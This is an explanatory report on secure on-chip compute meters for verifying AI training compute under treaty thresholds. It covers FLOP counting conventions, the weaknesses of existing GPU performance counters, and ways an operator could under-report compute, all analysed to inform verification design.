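# Protected hardware counters for measuring AI training compute under a treaty threshold

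## What is a compute meter, and what would a treaty use it for?

A compute meter is a counter, built into an AI chip or fitted beside it, that records how much arithmetic the chip has performed. Several proposed treaties would cap the arithmetic that may go into training a single AI model, and members would need a way to check that others comply. An ordinary counter would be of little use because the operator (the party that owns or runs the chips) could change its value. A secure meter is one that the operator can neither alter nor reset without authorisation. The verifier, which could be another state or an international inspectorate, would read the meter and compare the total with the operator's declarations.

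Nobody has yet published a working device of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated on-chip metering "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

### The quantity and the vocabulary

The chips in question are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as data-centre GPUs. Most of that arithmetic is adding and multiplying numbers in a format called floating point. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The plural is also FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed, and a secure meter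 is an odometer that the driver cannot wind back.

A current AI model is a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. During training, chips run examples through the network to get its predictions (the forward pass), work back from the errors to find how much each parameter contributed (the backward pass), and then adjust the parameters slightly. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass.

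Two cryptographic tools matter for reading a meter remotely. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any length. If the file changes, so does the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

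### Why agreements count training FLOP

A treaty on dangerous AI would ideally restrict dangerous capabilities directly. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a system can do only after its training, or even after its release. A developer can estimate training compute, the total FLOP spent on training a model, before the run begins. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes "scaling laws" under which a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Particular abilities can improve more abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

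Ansari also lists three practical reasons to regulate compute: large training runs need power-hungry facilities that outsiders can detect, exporters can withhold advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Training data and algorithms are much harder to police in these ways. A compute rule also doesn't affect most of the industry, since only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

The proxy misses some specialised models, in biology for instance, that need so little compute that a threshold would never catch them. It also misses inference, which is a larger omission. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on inference, although a widely used model can eventually use far more compute answering requests than it did in training.

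### The thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act classifies such a model as having "systemic risk" and requires its provider to assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026.

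In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, requiring companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (Federal Register, 2023). Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10²³. The order also covered large computing clusters, defined as networked machines in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Executive Order 14148 revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to a White House letter to Congress (2025).

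Both of these figures trigger duties but don't prohibit anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article IV of the draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For post-training, which means further training of an existing model and includes all further training of models that predate the treaty, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need an advance report containing the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, followed by written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

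Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses. They chose low ones because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and because they think setting a threshold too high would do enormous harm. They leave inference on existing models largely unrestricted, but this assumes the halt comes before anyone has trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe. After that, controls would have to cover inference as well.

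### A fleet of 100,000 chips

A hypothetical fleet of 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, makes these quantities concrete. Nvidia's H100, which Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing capacity, has nearly the same rated speed, 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second in a 16-bit format. They quote a price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, so the fleet's chips would cost about $3 billion.

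The fleet's combined peak is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which equals the cluster figure in the rescinded executive order. Training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. At 40% utilisation the fleet performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and dividing each threshold by that rate gives the time the fleet needs to reach it.

| Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Time for the fleet at 40% utilisation |
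|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty: advance report and approval | about 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on post-training | about 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on all training | about 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act: presumption of high-impact capabilities | about 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Executive Order 14110 (revoked): reporting | about 29 days |

So a fleet of this size could break the draft treaty's central prohibition overnight. The draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, but at the same utilisation they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

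Scher and colleagues, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, which the fleet could do in 28 and 35 hours respectively. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* implies about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, or just under six days. When that article appeared, no known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. That probably could not last, since by the article's figures the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Three years of that growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would give 1.3 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or one to two years of the fleet's time, though this is an extrapolation and not an estimate for any particular model. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so confident public estimates exist for only some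 models.

### Better algorithms and a fixed number

The main objection to any compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP today, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates, and in under 14 months at the fastest. Training that once took the example fleet a month would then take it a night.

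Averages also hide jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. Improvements made after the main training run add to the problem. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many of these methods use little compute but raise capabilities as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

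Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these objections. They see a threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and they expect regulators to revise the number as the technology changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), another treaty proposal, concedes that innovation would soon make any fixed number outdated and suggests using tests of model capabilities to recalibrate it. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Revision has been slower in practice. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

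The reply works better for a filter than for a ban. A filter set too low sends some harmless models to an unnecessary evaluation, whereas a ban set too high lets a dangerous model through with no further check. Some experts want the EU's filter raised from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because so many models now pass it, but a ban's threshold has to come down as dangerous capabilities require less compute. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, subject to later approval. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, since they doubt that revision alone could keep up. There is also a limit to how low a threshold can usefully go. *The Closing Window* notes that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

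The treaty threshold will probably change within the working life of a chip, so a meter should keep a running total that a verifier can compare with the threshold in force, rather than have a limit fixed in the silicon at the factory.

### Why self-reported totals fail between rivals

Existing rules rely on companies to report their own training compute, as Executive Order 14110 did. In the EU, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, providers estimate their training compute, keep a record of the method and notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. At 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the largest training run the draft treaty would permit. Ansari looked for independent technical checks on such figures in the EU, the United States and the United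 Kingdom and found none.

An operator could understate its training compute by misreporting a single input. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways of estimating training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation. Suppose the example fleet trains for 29 days at 40% utilisation, but its operator declares 20%. The declared total is then 5 × 10²⁵, half the true 10²⁶, and no one could detect the error from the declaration alone. The operator could also leave the run out of its declaration.

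Within its own country, a regulator can demand records, question staff and impose penalties, so an honest estimate with a generous margin may be good enough. But a state has no such powers over a rival. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they conclude that voluntary declarations could not sustain an agreement. Their draft therefore begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms. They argue that finer-grained monitoring would allow more use of the chips with fewer inspections.

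*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides treaty enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. A meter would help only with the first. Four of the eight proposals the paper compares include some form of on-chip verification. Its fallback when monitoring leaves doubt is to switch the hardware off, so much of a meter's value would lie in letting permitted work continue.

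### What the meter has to achieve

The verifier needs to know how much of the measured compute was used for training. A fleet that only answers users' requests also performs 10²⁴ FLOP every seven hours at 40% utilisation, and no training threshold forbids that. A total of all arithmetic would therefore make every busy data centre appear to breach the treaty. The parties also need a common rule for what counts as one operation, because chips compute in several number formats.

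The operator must not be able to lower the total. A 29-day run may well include restarts and power cuts, and the operator could use any of them to reset the counter to zero or restore an earlier value. How much physical attack the meter must withstand depends on who the operator is. For states, Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than supposedly unbreachable hardware.

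Readings have to be genuine and current. If the signing key has stayed secret, a digital signature can show which chip's meter produced a reading, but not when. If the operator saves the signed readings from day 5 of the run and presents them on day 29, every signature is valid, but the readings add up to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of the compute actually used.

Finally, the verifier has to add up the readings of all the chips that took part. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread evenly over the fleet is only 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip, a thousandth of the draft treaty's lowest threshold. An operator might also divide the work among sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models training on groups of chips that are each too small for the draft treaty to require monitoring. It recommends registering clusters that exceed a set computing speed or memory, so that such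 groups are counted too.

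## Why can a verifier not rely on the performance counters already in AI chips?

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites. A treaty verifier can't rely on them, because chip makers designed them to help users write faster software. The operator of the machines chooses what the counters record, can reset them to zero, and runs the software that reads them.

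### How a performance counter works

A performance counter is a register, a small storage location in the chip that holds one number. A circuit increases the number whenever a particular event occurs, such as the execution of an instruction. The chip can detect far more kinds of events than it can count at once, so software first has to select which ones to count.

Nvidia's *Profiling Guide* explains how this works in Nsight Compute, its tool for examining GPU programs. A GPU runs short programs called kernels, and a training run launches enormous numbers of them. The user starts an application through Nsight Compute and chooses which kernels to measure and which measurements to take. The tool inserts measurement libraries into the application, where they intercept the application's commands to the driver, the software that controls the GPU. When the libraries detect a kernel launch, they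 collect the chosen measurements and send them to the user.

If the user asks for more measurements than the counters can take at once, the tool runs the same kernel several times and counts different events on each pass. It saves the memory the kernel can access and restores whatever the kernel changed, so every pass starts from the same data. Another mode reruns the whole application for each group of events, which works only if the application behaves identically each time. A single pass may also miss part of the chip. Nvidia's *Performance Counters*, an older document, describes a fast setting that samples as many hardware units as one pass allows and reports the percentage it observed.

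The performance counters already in AI chips suit a programmer who wants to know why one kernel is slow and so needs many measurements of a few kernels. A verifier needs only one measurement, the amount of arithmetic, but needs it for every kernel the chip runs over several years.

### Power, temperature and utilisation

Nvidia's management library, NVML, provides a different kind of measurement, which data centres use to check that their chips are healthy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of its readings to identify training: how busy the processor is, how busy its memory is, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the GPU and its host computer. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation offers these readings, and taking them once a second doesn't measurably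 slow the chip.

None of the nine is a count of operations, and converting them into one is unreliable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied the conversion from power in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much this energy varies on Nvidia A100 GPUs, then assumed that the verifier had a perfect power meter outside the chip. In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. An NVML power reading is even weaker evidence because it reaches the verifier through the operator's own software.

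The nine readings are also momentary, and the chip keeps no running total of them. If nobody reads them for a week, a verifier cannot use the chip to reconstruct the missing week.

### The cost of detailed profiling

A treaty that required operators to run Nsight Compute all the time could slow training severely. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method called Wave, which uses the tool's counters to check what kind of model a GPU is running, and put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%. At those rates a job takes 13 to 54 times as long as usual, so the example fleet's 29-day run would last between one year and more than four. This is only a rough guide to training, because sept-usc's *Wave*, the published code for the method, measures the slowdown during inference.

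Very little of this overhead comes from the counting circuits. Nvidia describes the overhead of hardware measurements as very low. Repeating kernels and saving and restoring memory between passes add much more. Patching, which adds instructions to the kernel to count events in software, has the highest overhead. Where the hardware supports it, a profiler can avoid most of this overhead. Nvidia's *Advanced Learning* page describes a graphics tool that reads counters at regular intervals in a single pass, with minimal overhead. A secure meter would always count the same few events, so it would never need to run a kernel twice. Wave's overhead is therefore a good reason not to use today's profiler as a treaty monitor, but it is weak evidence of how much overhead a purpose-built meter would add.

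### From the circuit to the verifier

In the example fleet's 29-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, each chip's share of the work is 10²¹ FLOP. With ordinary counters, that number has to pass through five stages to reach the verifier, and the operator can interfere at each one.

| Stage | Normal function | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Software selects the events, kernels and hardware units to count | Leave out arithmetic, or some of the kernels |
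| Register | The circuit adds up the selected events | Reset the number to zero |
| Driver | The driver passes the number to the program that requested it | Return a different number |
| Host software | A program on the host computer stores the readings and adds them up | Edit or delete readings |
| Transmission | The host computer sends the result to the verifier | Withhold it, or send an old one |

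The GPU's firmware, the built-in software that runs on the chip, is a partial exception. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), the chip maker signs the firmware and keeps its source code secret. That makes it harder for the operator to replace, but a foreign verifier can't inspect it either. The signature also doesn't protect the readings. The same paper reports that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

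Four separate failures follow from the table.

If the operator resets a chip's performance counter one day before the training run ends, the counter finishes at about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 3.5% of the chip's real total. The verifier will find no error in that number, because it is a correct count of everything since the reset.

**The operator can leave work unmeasured.** It could measure half the kernels and report an accurate total for that half, or switch collection off on selected days. The verifier then can't tell an unmeasured chip from an idle one. The verifier can demand readings at fixed times, but these don't help if the operator has set the register to count something other than arithmetic.

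The operator can alter the count before it reaches the verifier. With a modified driver that divides every value by ten, a chip that performed 10²¹ FLOP would appear to have performed 10²⁰. The verifier can't rely on the chip's power and temperature readings to expose this, even though a chip working at full speed runs hot, because those readings pass through the same software and the operator can alter them to match.

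**The operator sends an old reading.** The operator could record a chip's readings for a month while the chip answers users' requests, then send them again during a training run. Every value would be a genuine measurement from the right chip. Rahman and Tajdari warn of this attack and of a live version, in which the operator sends readings from a chip doing permitted work in place of those from the chip that is training.

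Fixing one of these failures does little to fix the others. For example, if the chip maker removed the reset function, the operator could still modify the driver.

### Why a signature from the host computer doesn't help

Having the host computer sign each reading before sending it would not prove that the reading is genuine, because the operator owns the computer. The operator can copy the secret key from memory or have the signing program sign false readings.

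A signature prevents none of the four failures. After a reset, the program signs 3.5 × 10¹⁹. If the operator measured only half the kernels, the program signs half the total, and if the driver has divided the count by ten, the program signs a tenth of it. The operator can also run last month's readings through the program today and get them signed with today's date. The verifier could send an unpredictable number, known as a nonce, for the program to include in the signed message, but the program would attach the new nonce to the old reading.

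Moving the signing key into a separate security chip would stop the operator from copying it, but the chip would still sign whatever the host computer gave it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that nobody can trust the output of a security module, even one that works correctly, if its input is corrupt. A signature protects a number only after it has been signed. To protect the count from the operator, the hardware that signs it must itself be protected and must receive the count directly from the counting circuit.

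Rahman and Tajdari accept that their own method depends on protections of this kind. They ask for a route from the sensor to the monitoring program that the operator can't tamper with, signatures from a key held in hardware, a way to stop the operator passing off old readings as new, and a check at start-up that the machine is running the approved monitoring program. Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant routes for reading the chip, and monitoring firmware that can prove its identity to an outsider, do not yet exist. Even if they did, a running total would also need protection against the operator resetting the register before anyone read it.

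### How a secure meter differs

Users can control and reset performance counters, according to O'Gara and colleagues, who contrast them with what they call secure meters. Users should not be able to control or reset a secure meter, which would reset only in permitted circumstances, such as when a licence to use the chip is renewed. The trusted parts of the chip should also be able to read the meter securely, so that they can attest to where the reading came from.

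They list five quantities that a secure meter should be able to count:

- arithmetic operations;
- all instructions;
- use of the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices;
- data moved to and from memory;
- data sent off the chip.

Only the first corresponds directly to a treaty threshold. The last would let a regulator check a limit on how fast chips may exchange data. Such a limit is one way to stop an operator from combining too many chips into a single cluster.

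All five resemble things that performance counters already measure, so much of the counting circuitry might carry over. Taking control away from the user is the difficult part, which O'Gara and colleagues leave as a research problem, along with protecting the numbers as they travel between parts of the chip. Ansari compares three designs and considers adapting existing counters the weakest against a hostile operator, because firmware interfaces give access to the counters.

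### How accurate are the counters?

Even when nobody interferes with the counters, they may be wrong, and there is less published evidence of their accuracy than a treaty would need. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Trippel and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware counter measurements as noisy and offers a method for reconciling them with what experts believe a processor is doing. When applied to the part of Intel's Haswell processors that manages memory, the method revealed several behaviours that the documentation barely described or left out. Undocumented behaviour can add unexpected events to a count. But Haswell is a family of ordinary computer processors, and comparable work on the operation counts of data-centre GPUs is hard to find.

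Wave offers a limited check. Its published code compares the number of bytes the counters recorded a GPU loading with the number expected from theory. But its tests of model size generate only two tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model produces), which is far from weeks of training.

Kimpson and colleagues note that Nvidia's NVML documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on older GPU generations but no figure for the A100's energy counter. Rahman and Tajdari checked the reported power against a smart plug for 49 workloads on one desktop computer. The plug measured the whole machine, so this was only an approximate check of the GPU's own figure.

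Small errors would matter in a treaty. An error of 5% on the example fleet's 29-day run is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to hide five training runs at the draft treaty's limit. Random errors would largely cancel out across 100,000 chips, but a bias in the design would affect every chip in the same direction, so the parties would have to test for it before relying on the totals.

### Where ordinary counters are good enough

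Ordinary counters work well when the person reading them has no reason to cheat, such as a programmer tuning software. An honest developer could also use them to improve its report of training compute. Training repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, so the developer could profile a few steps and multiply by the total number of steps, which would avoid most of the slowdown from profiling. The regulator would still have to trust the developer about that total.

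Cloud companies are in a stronger position because they own the machines their customers use. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between customers who rent GPU time, who control only the programs they run, and operators, who control all the software. A cloud company can read the counters through its own software, which the customer can't alter. According to Ansari, such companies already record chip-hours, chip type, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection, and a regulator could use these records now. But each company sees only its own machines, and the records don't cover organisations that run their own chips. The records are also weaker evidence between rival states, because the cloud company may be the party under inspection.

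The existing counters are also useful for research. Rahman and Tajdari collected 445,310 sets of NVML readings from 1,404 runs of known workloads, and used them to build and attack a program that recognises training. *Penrose* (2025) proposes a way to gather performance data from GPUs in everyday use while protecting their owners' privacy, so that chip designers can learn how people use their products. Data collected with owners' cooperation could also help the designers of a secure meter decide which events to count.

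## What exactly should the meter count?

A treaty threshold limits FLOP, so a secure meter would most naturally count arithmetic operations. Four other quantities also give some indication of how much arithmetic a chip has done, and some are easier to measure.

| Quantity | Where to measure it | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | Circuits that send instructions to the arithmetic units | All the arithmetic, separately for each number format | The purpose of the work |
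| Matrix-unit activity | The tensor cores | Nearly all the arithmetic in ordinary training | Arithmetic on the chip's other units |
| Clock cycles | The clock circuit | The most work the chip could have done | The work it actually did |
| Memory traffic | The memory controllers | Data moved to and from memory | Repeated arithmetic on data already inside the chip |
| Energy | The power supply, on or off the chip | Every kind of activity, declared or not | What the chip used the energy for |

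An accelerator running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and about 1.8 billion clock cycles per second performs roughly 550,000 operations per cycle. The meter would count instructions and add a fixed number of operations for each, rather than count operations one at a time. For example, an instruction that multiplies a 16 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 8 matrix performs 2,048 multiplications and 2,048 additions, so the meter would add 4,096.

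The simplest meter would count only operations on the tensor cores. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes matrix multiplication as the main operation in training and treats the rest as small enough to ignore. Developers who want their training to run fast do these multiplications on tensor cores, but an operator trying to evade the meter could move them to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. Training would be several times slower, but a tensor-core meter would stay at zero. The meter therefore has to count operations on both types of unit.

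Clock cycles give a loose upper limit on the work done, since a chip can only do so much in each cycle. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training at 20% to 60%, so assuming that every cycle was full would overstate the work by a factor of 1.7 to 5. The factor doubles if the verifier also has to assume that the chip used a number format twice as fast as the declared one. A cycle count is still a useful check, because a meter that reports more operations than the cycles allow must be faulty.

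Memory traffic is a much worse substitute. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP and moves at least 6 × 10⁸ bytes, or about 3,300 FLOP per byte. Multiplying one of those matrices by a single column of numbers, as a chip does when it generates text for one user, takes about one FLOP per byte. Memory traffic therefore can't serve as a measure of FLOP, though the difference in ratios may help distinguish training from inference. Energy has the conversion problem that Kimpson and colleagues documented, but it is the only one of the five quantities that a verifier can measure outside the chip with its own equipment.

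### What counts as one operation

Most AI arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Accelerators do both in one step, called a multiply-add. Chip makers' advertised speeds and published estimates of training compute follow the usual convention of counting this step as two operations, though an engineer could reasonably count it as one. A treaty should also count two, because if the meter counted one, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit twice as much training as the drafters intended.

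It is harder to decide how to count operations in different number formats. Chips can work with 32-, 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers, and each halving typically doubles the speed. Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally, because a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The alternative is to weight operations by bit length, so that an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one. This would keep the count roughly in line with chip-hours, but an operator could switch to 8-bit arithmetic and do twice as many operations under the same limit, probably with little loss of capability. Equal counting therefore looks better for a treaty, although the evidence for it compares 32-bit with 16-bit training and is weaker support for counting 4-bit operations in full.

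Erben and colleagues make one exception to equal counting, for BitNet, a network design that replaces most multiplications with very simple operations on one-bit numbers. They suggest that the estimate for such a model could be as little as a thirty-eighth of the usual figure. But 38 is the ratio of the energy the two kinds of operation use, and the number of operations does not fall nearly as much. If a treaty adopted this lower estimate, a developer could train a far larger BitNet model under the same limit.

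Some chips can also skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's version requires half the parameters in each small group to be zero and skips those parameters. Erben and colleagues count only the operations on the non-zero parameters. They apply the same principle to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. This rule is practical for a meter because a circuit can easily count the operations a chip performs but has no record of the ones it skips. If the chip performs a multiplication by zero, the meter should count it, since checking every number for zeros would add hardware for no benefit.

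The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, whereas the revoked American executive order also counted integer operations. Operators could evade a meter that ignored integers by training in 8-bit integer arithmetic, which many accelerators support at high speed. But every program also uses integer operations for housekeeping, such as tracking memory addresses, and these have nothing to do with the size of a model. A workable rule would count integer multiplications and additions in the tensor cores, along with equivalent matrix arithmetic done elsewhere, and exclude the housekeeping.

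Suppose a training run consists of 2 × 10²⁴ multiply-adds in 8-bit arithmetic, and the chips skip half of them because one of the numbers is zero. The recorded total depends on which rules the treaty applies:

| Rules | Recorded total | Share of the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two operations per multiply-add, all formats equal, skipped zeros included | 4 × 10²⁴ | 400% |
| As above, but skipped zeros left out | 2 × 10²⁴ | 200% |
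| As above, and 8-bit operations count half | 1 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| As above, and a multiply-add counts as one | 5 × 10²³ | 50% |

The chips do the same work in all four cases. If the 8-bit numbers were integers and the treaty counted only floating-point operations, the total would be zero.

Negotiators could disagree about these rules for years, and new number formats will keep appearing. The meter can avoid some of the difficulty by keeping a separate raw count for each format, with multiply-adds on dense and sparse matrices recorded separately. The verifier would then apply the weights in force when it read the meter. Separate counts would also solve a problem that Erben and colleagues describe with today's utilisation figures, which do not show whether a chip was training in 16-bit arithmetic or answering requests in 8-bit arithmetic at the same time. They recommend assuming the faster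 format throughout, which may overstate the total.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

Until meters exist, developers and regulators have to calculate training compute. Besides the hardware calculation in the first section (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time), Erben and colleagues set out one that starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token if the model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. The forward pass takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes the other four, because the chip has to calculate how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on each layer's inputs, and each calculation takes two operations.

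Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, shows how the methods compare. The model formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and an assumed utilisation of 40%, those chips would reach the same total in 67 days, a plausible length for a run of this size.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with others in the same text. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) counts both parts for a standard transformer. For each token, a layer of width *h* needs 72*h*² operations for its parameters and 12*sh* for attention, where *s* is the length of the text in tokens. Attention therefore increases the parameter count of operations by a fraction *s*/(6*h*). At a width of 16,384, this is about 8% for texts of 8,192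 tokens but 133% for texts of 131,072. A model that compares each token only with earlier ones can avoid about half of the attention operations. Only about 5% of Llama 3.1's training used very long texts, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% above the simple formula. A developer who trained mainly on long texts could leave out a large part of the total by using the simple formula.

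The number 6 also depends on the training method. Parameters that the developer keeps fixed need only about four operations per token. Some methods of training on human preferences run a second, fixed copy of the model alongside the first, which raises the figure to eight. The verifier would have to learn all this from the developer, along with the parameter and token counts, which companies often keep secret. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it reveals less, is simple, and works for any training method.

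The two methods are less independent than they appear. Developers usually publish model FLOP utilisation, which they calculate by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations needed per token, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If a verifier puts this figure into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and leaves 6 × parameters × tokens. The two answers will then agree even if the developer has lied about the number of tokens.

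When the inputs do come from separate records, the two estimates usually differ somewhat. Erben and colleagues compare both methods for 23 models and find that the results typically differ by a factor of about 1.4. They suggest that EU guidance use the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which lies closer to the smaller one. This may be reasonable for honest companies, but it would be dangerous between rivals. If the hardware figure is 10²⁵ FLOP and the operator declares a model figure of 10²⁴, the harmonic mean is only 1.8 × 10²⁴. A verifier with a trustworthy meter should not average the meter's reading with any figure the operator declares.

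### Recomputed results

Even when a developer reports its inputs honestly, the chips may perform many more operations than the model formula predicts. The forward pass produces many intermediate results that the backward pass needs later. Storing them all can use up a chip's memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them during the backward pass.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. The operator may be telling the truth about the size of the model and the amount of data. But Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could also use such a gap to hide other work, by claiming to have recomputed results that it actually stored and spending the spare 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on something else.

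Their figure of 50% is higher than recomputation would normally explain. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds two operations to the usual six, an increase of 33%. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* describes a selective method that repeats only parts of the attention step. For the network above, with texts of 8,192 tokens, this adds 2.6%. Hardware failures also cause some extra work, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1%. A verifier who knew which method the operator claimed to use could work out roughly how large the gap should be and ask about any excess.

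A circuit can observe only the larger number, the operations the chip has performed. It cannot distinguish the first calculation of a result from the second. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart write that utilisation is easier for an outsider to measure from all the chip's operations than from tokens, because the token-based figure requires knowledge of the model.

The treaty could therefore set its limit in operations performed, which would be somewhat stricter for developers who recompute. A run that repeats every forward pass would have to stop at the equivalent of 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP under the model formula to stay below 10²⁴ in total. That would put operators with less memory per chip at a disadvantage, and they would probably ask for a deduction. Granting one would make the treaty depend again on the operator's description of its own software. If the parties consider the rule too strict, it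 would be safer to raise the limit slightly for everyone.

A count of all operations performed includes failed experiments and data preparation, which Erben and colleagues would leave out of a model's total. Excluding them requires tracing which operations contributed to the finished model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes doing this with a guarantee processor, a separate trusted processor that monitors the accelerator and attaches a record of past FLOP to each intermediate result.

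### How large a number the meter must hold

A register has a fixed number of bits, so after reaching its largest value it overflows and starts again from zero. A 64-bit register can hold numbers up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would reach in about 5.1 hours.

In the example fleet's 29-day run, each chip performs 10²¹ FLOP. Even without tampering, a 64-bit register would overflow 54 times and finish at about 3.9 × 10¹⁸, or 0.4% of the true count. The verifier could read the register every few hours and add up the differences, but a single missed reading would leave it unsure how many times the register had overflowed. It would also have trouble telling an overflow from a reset.

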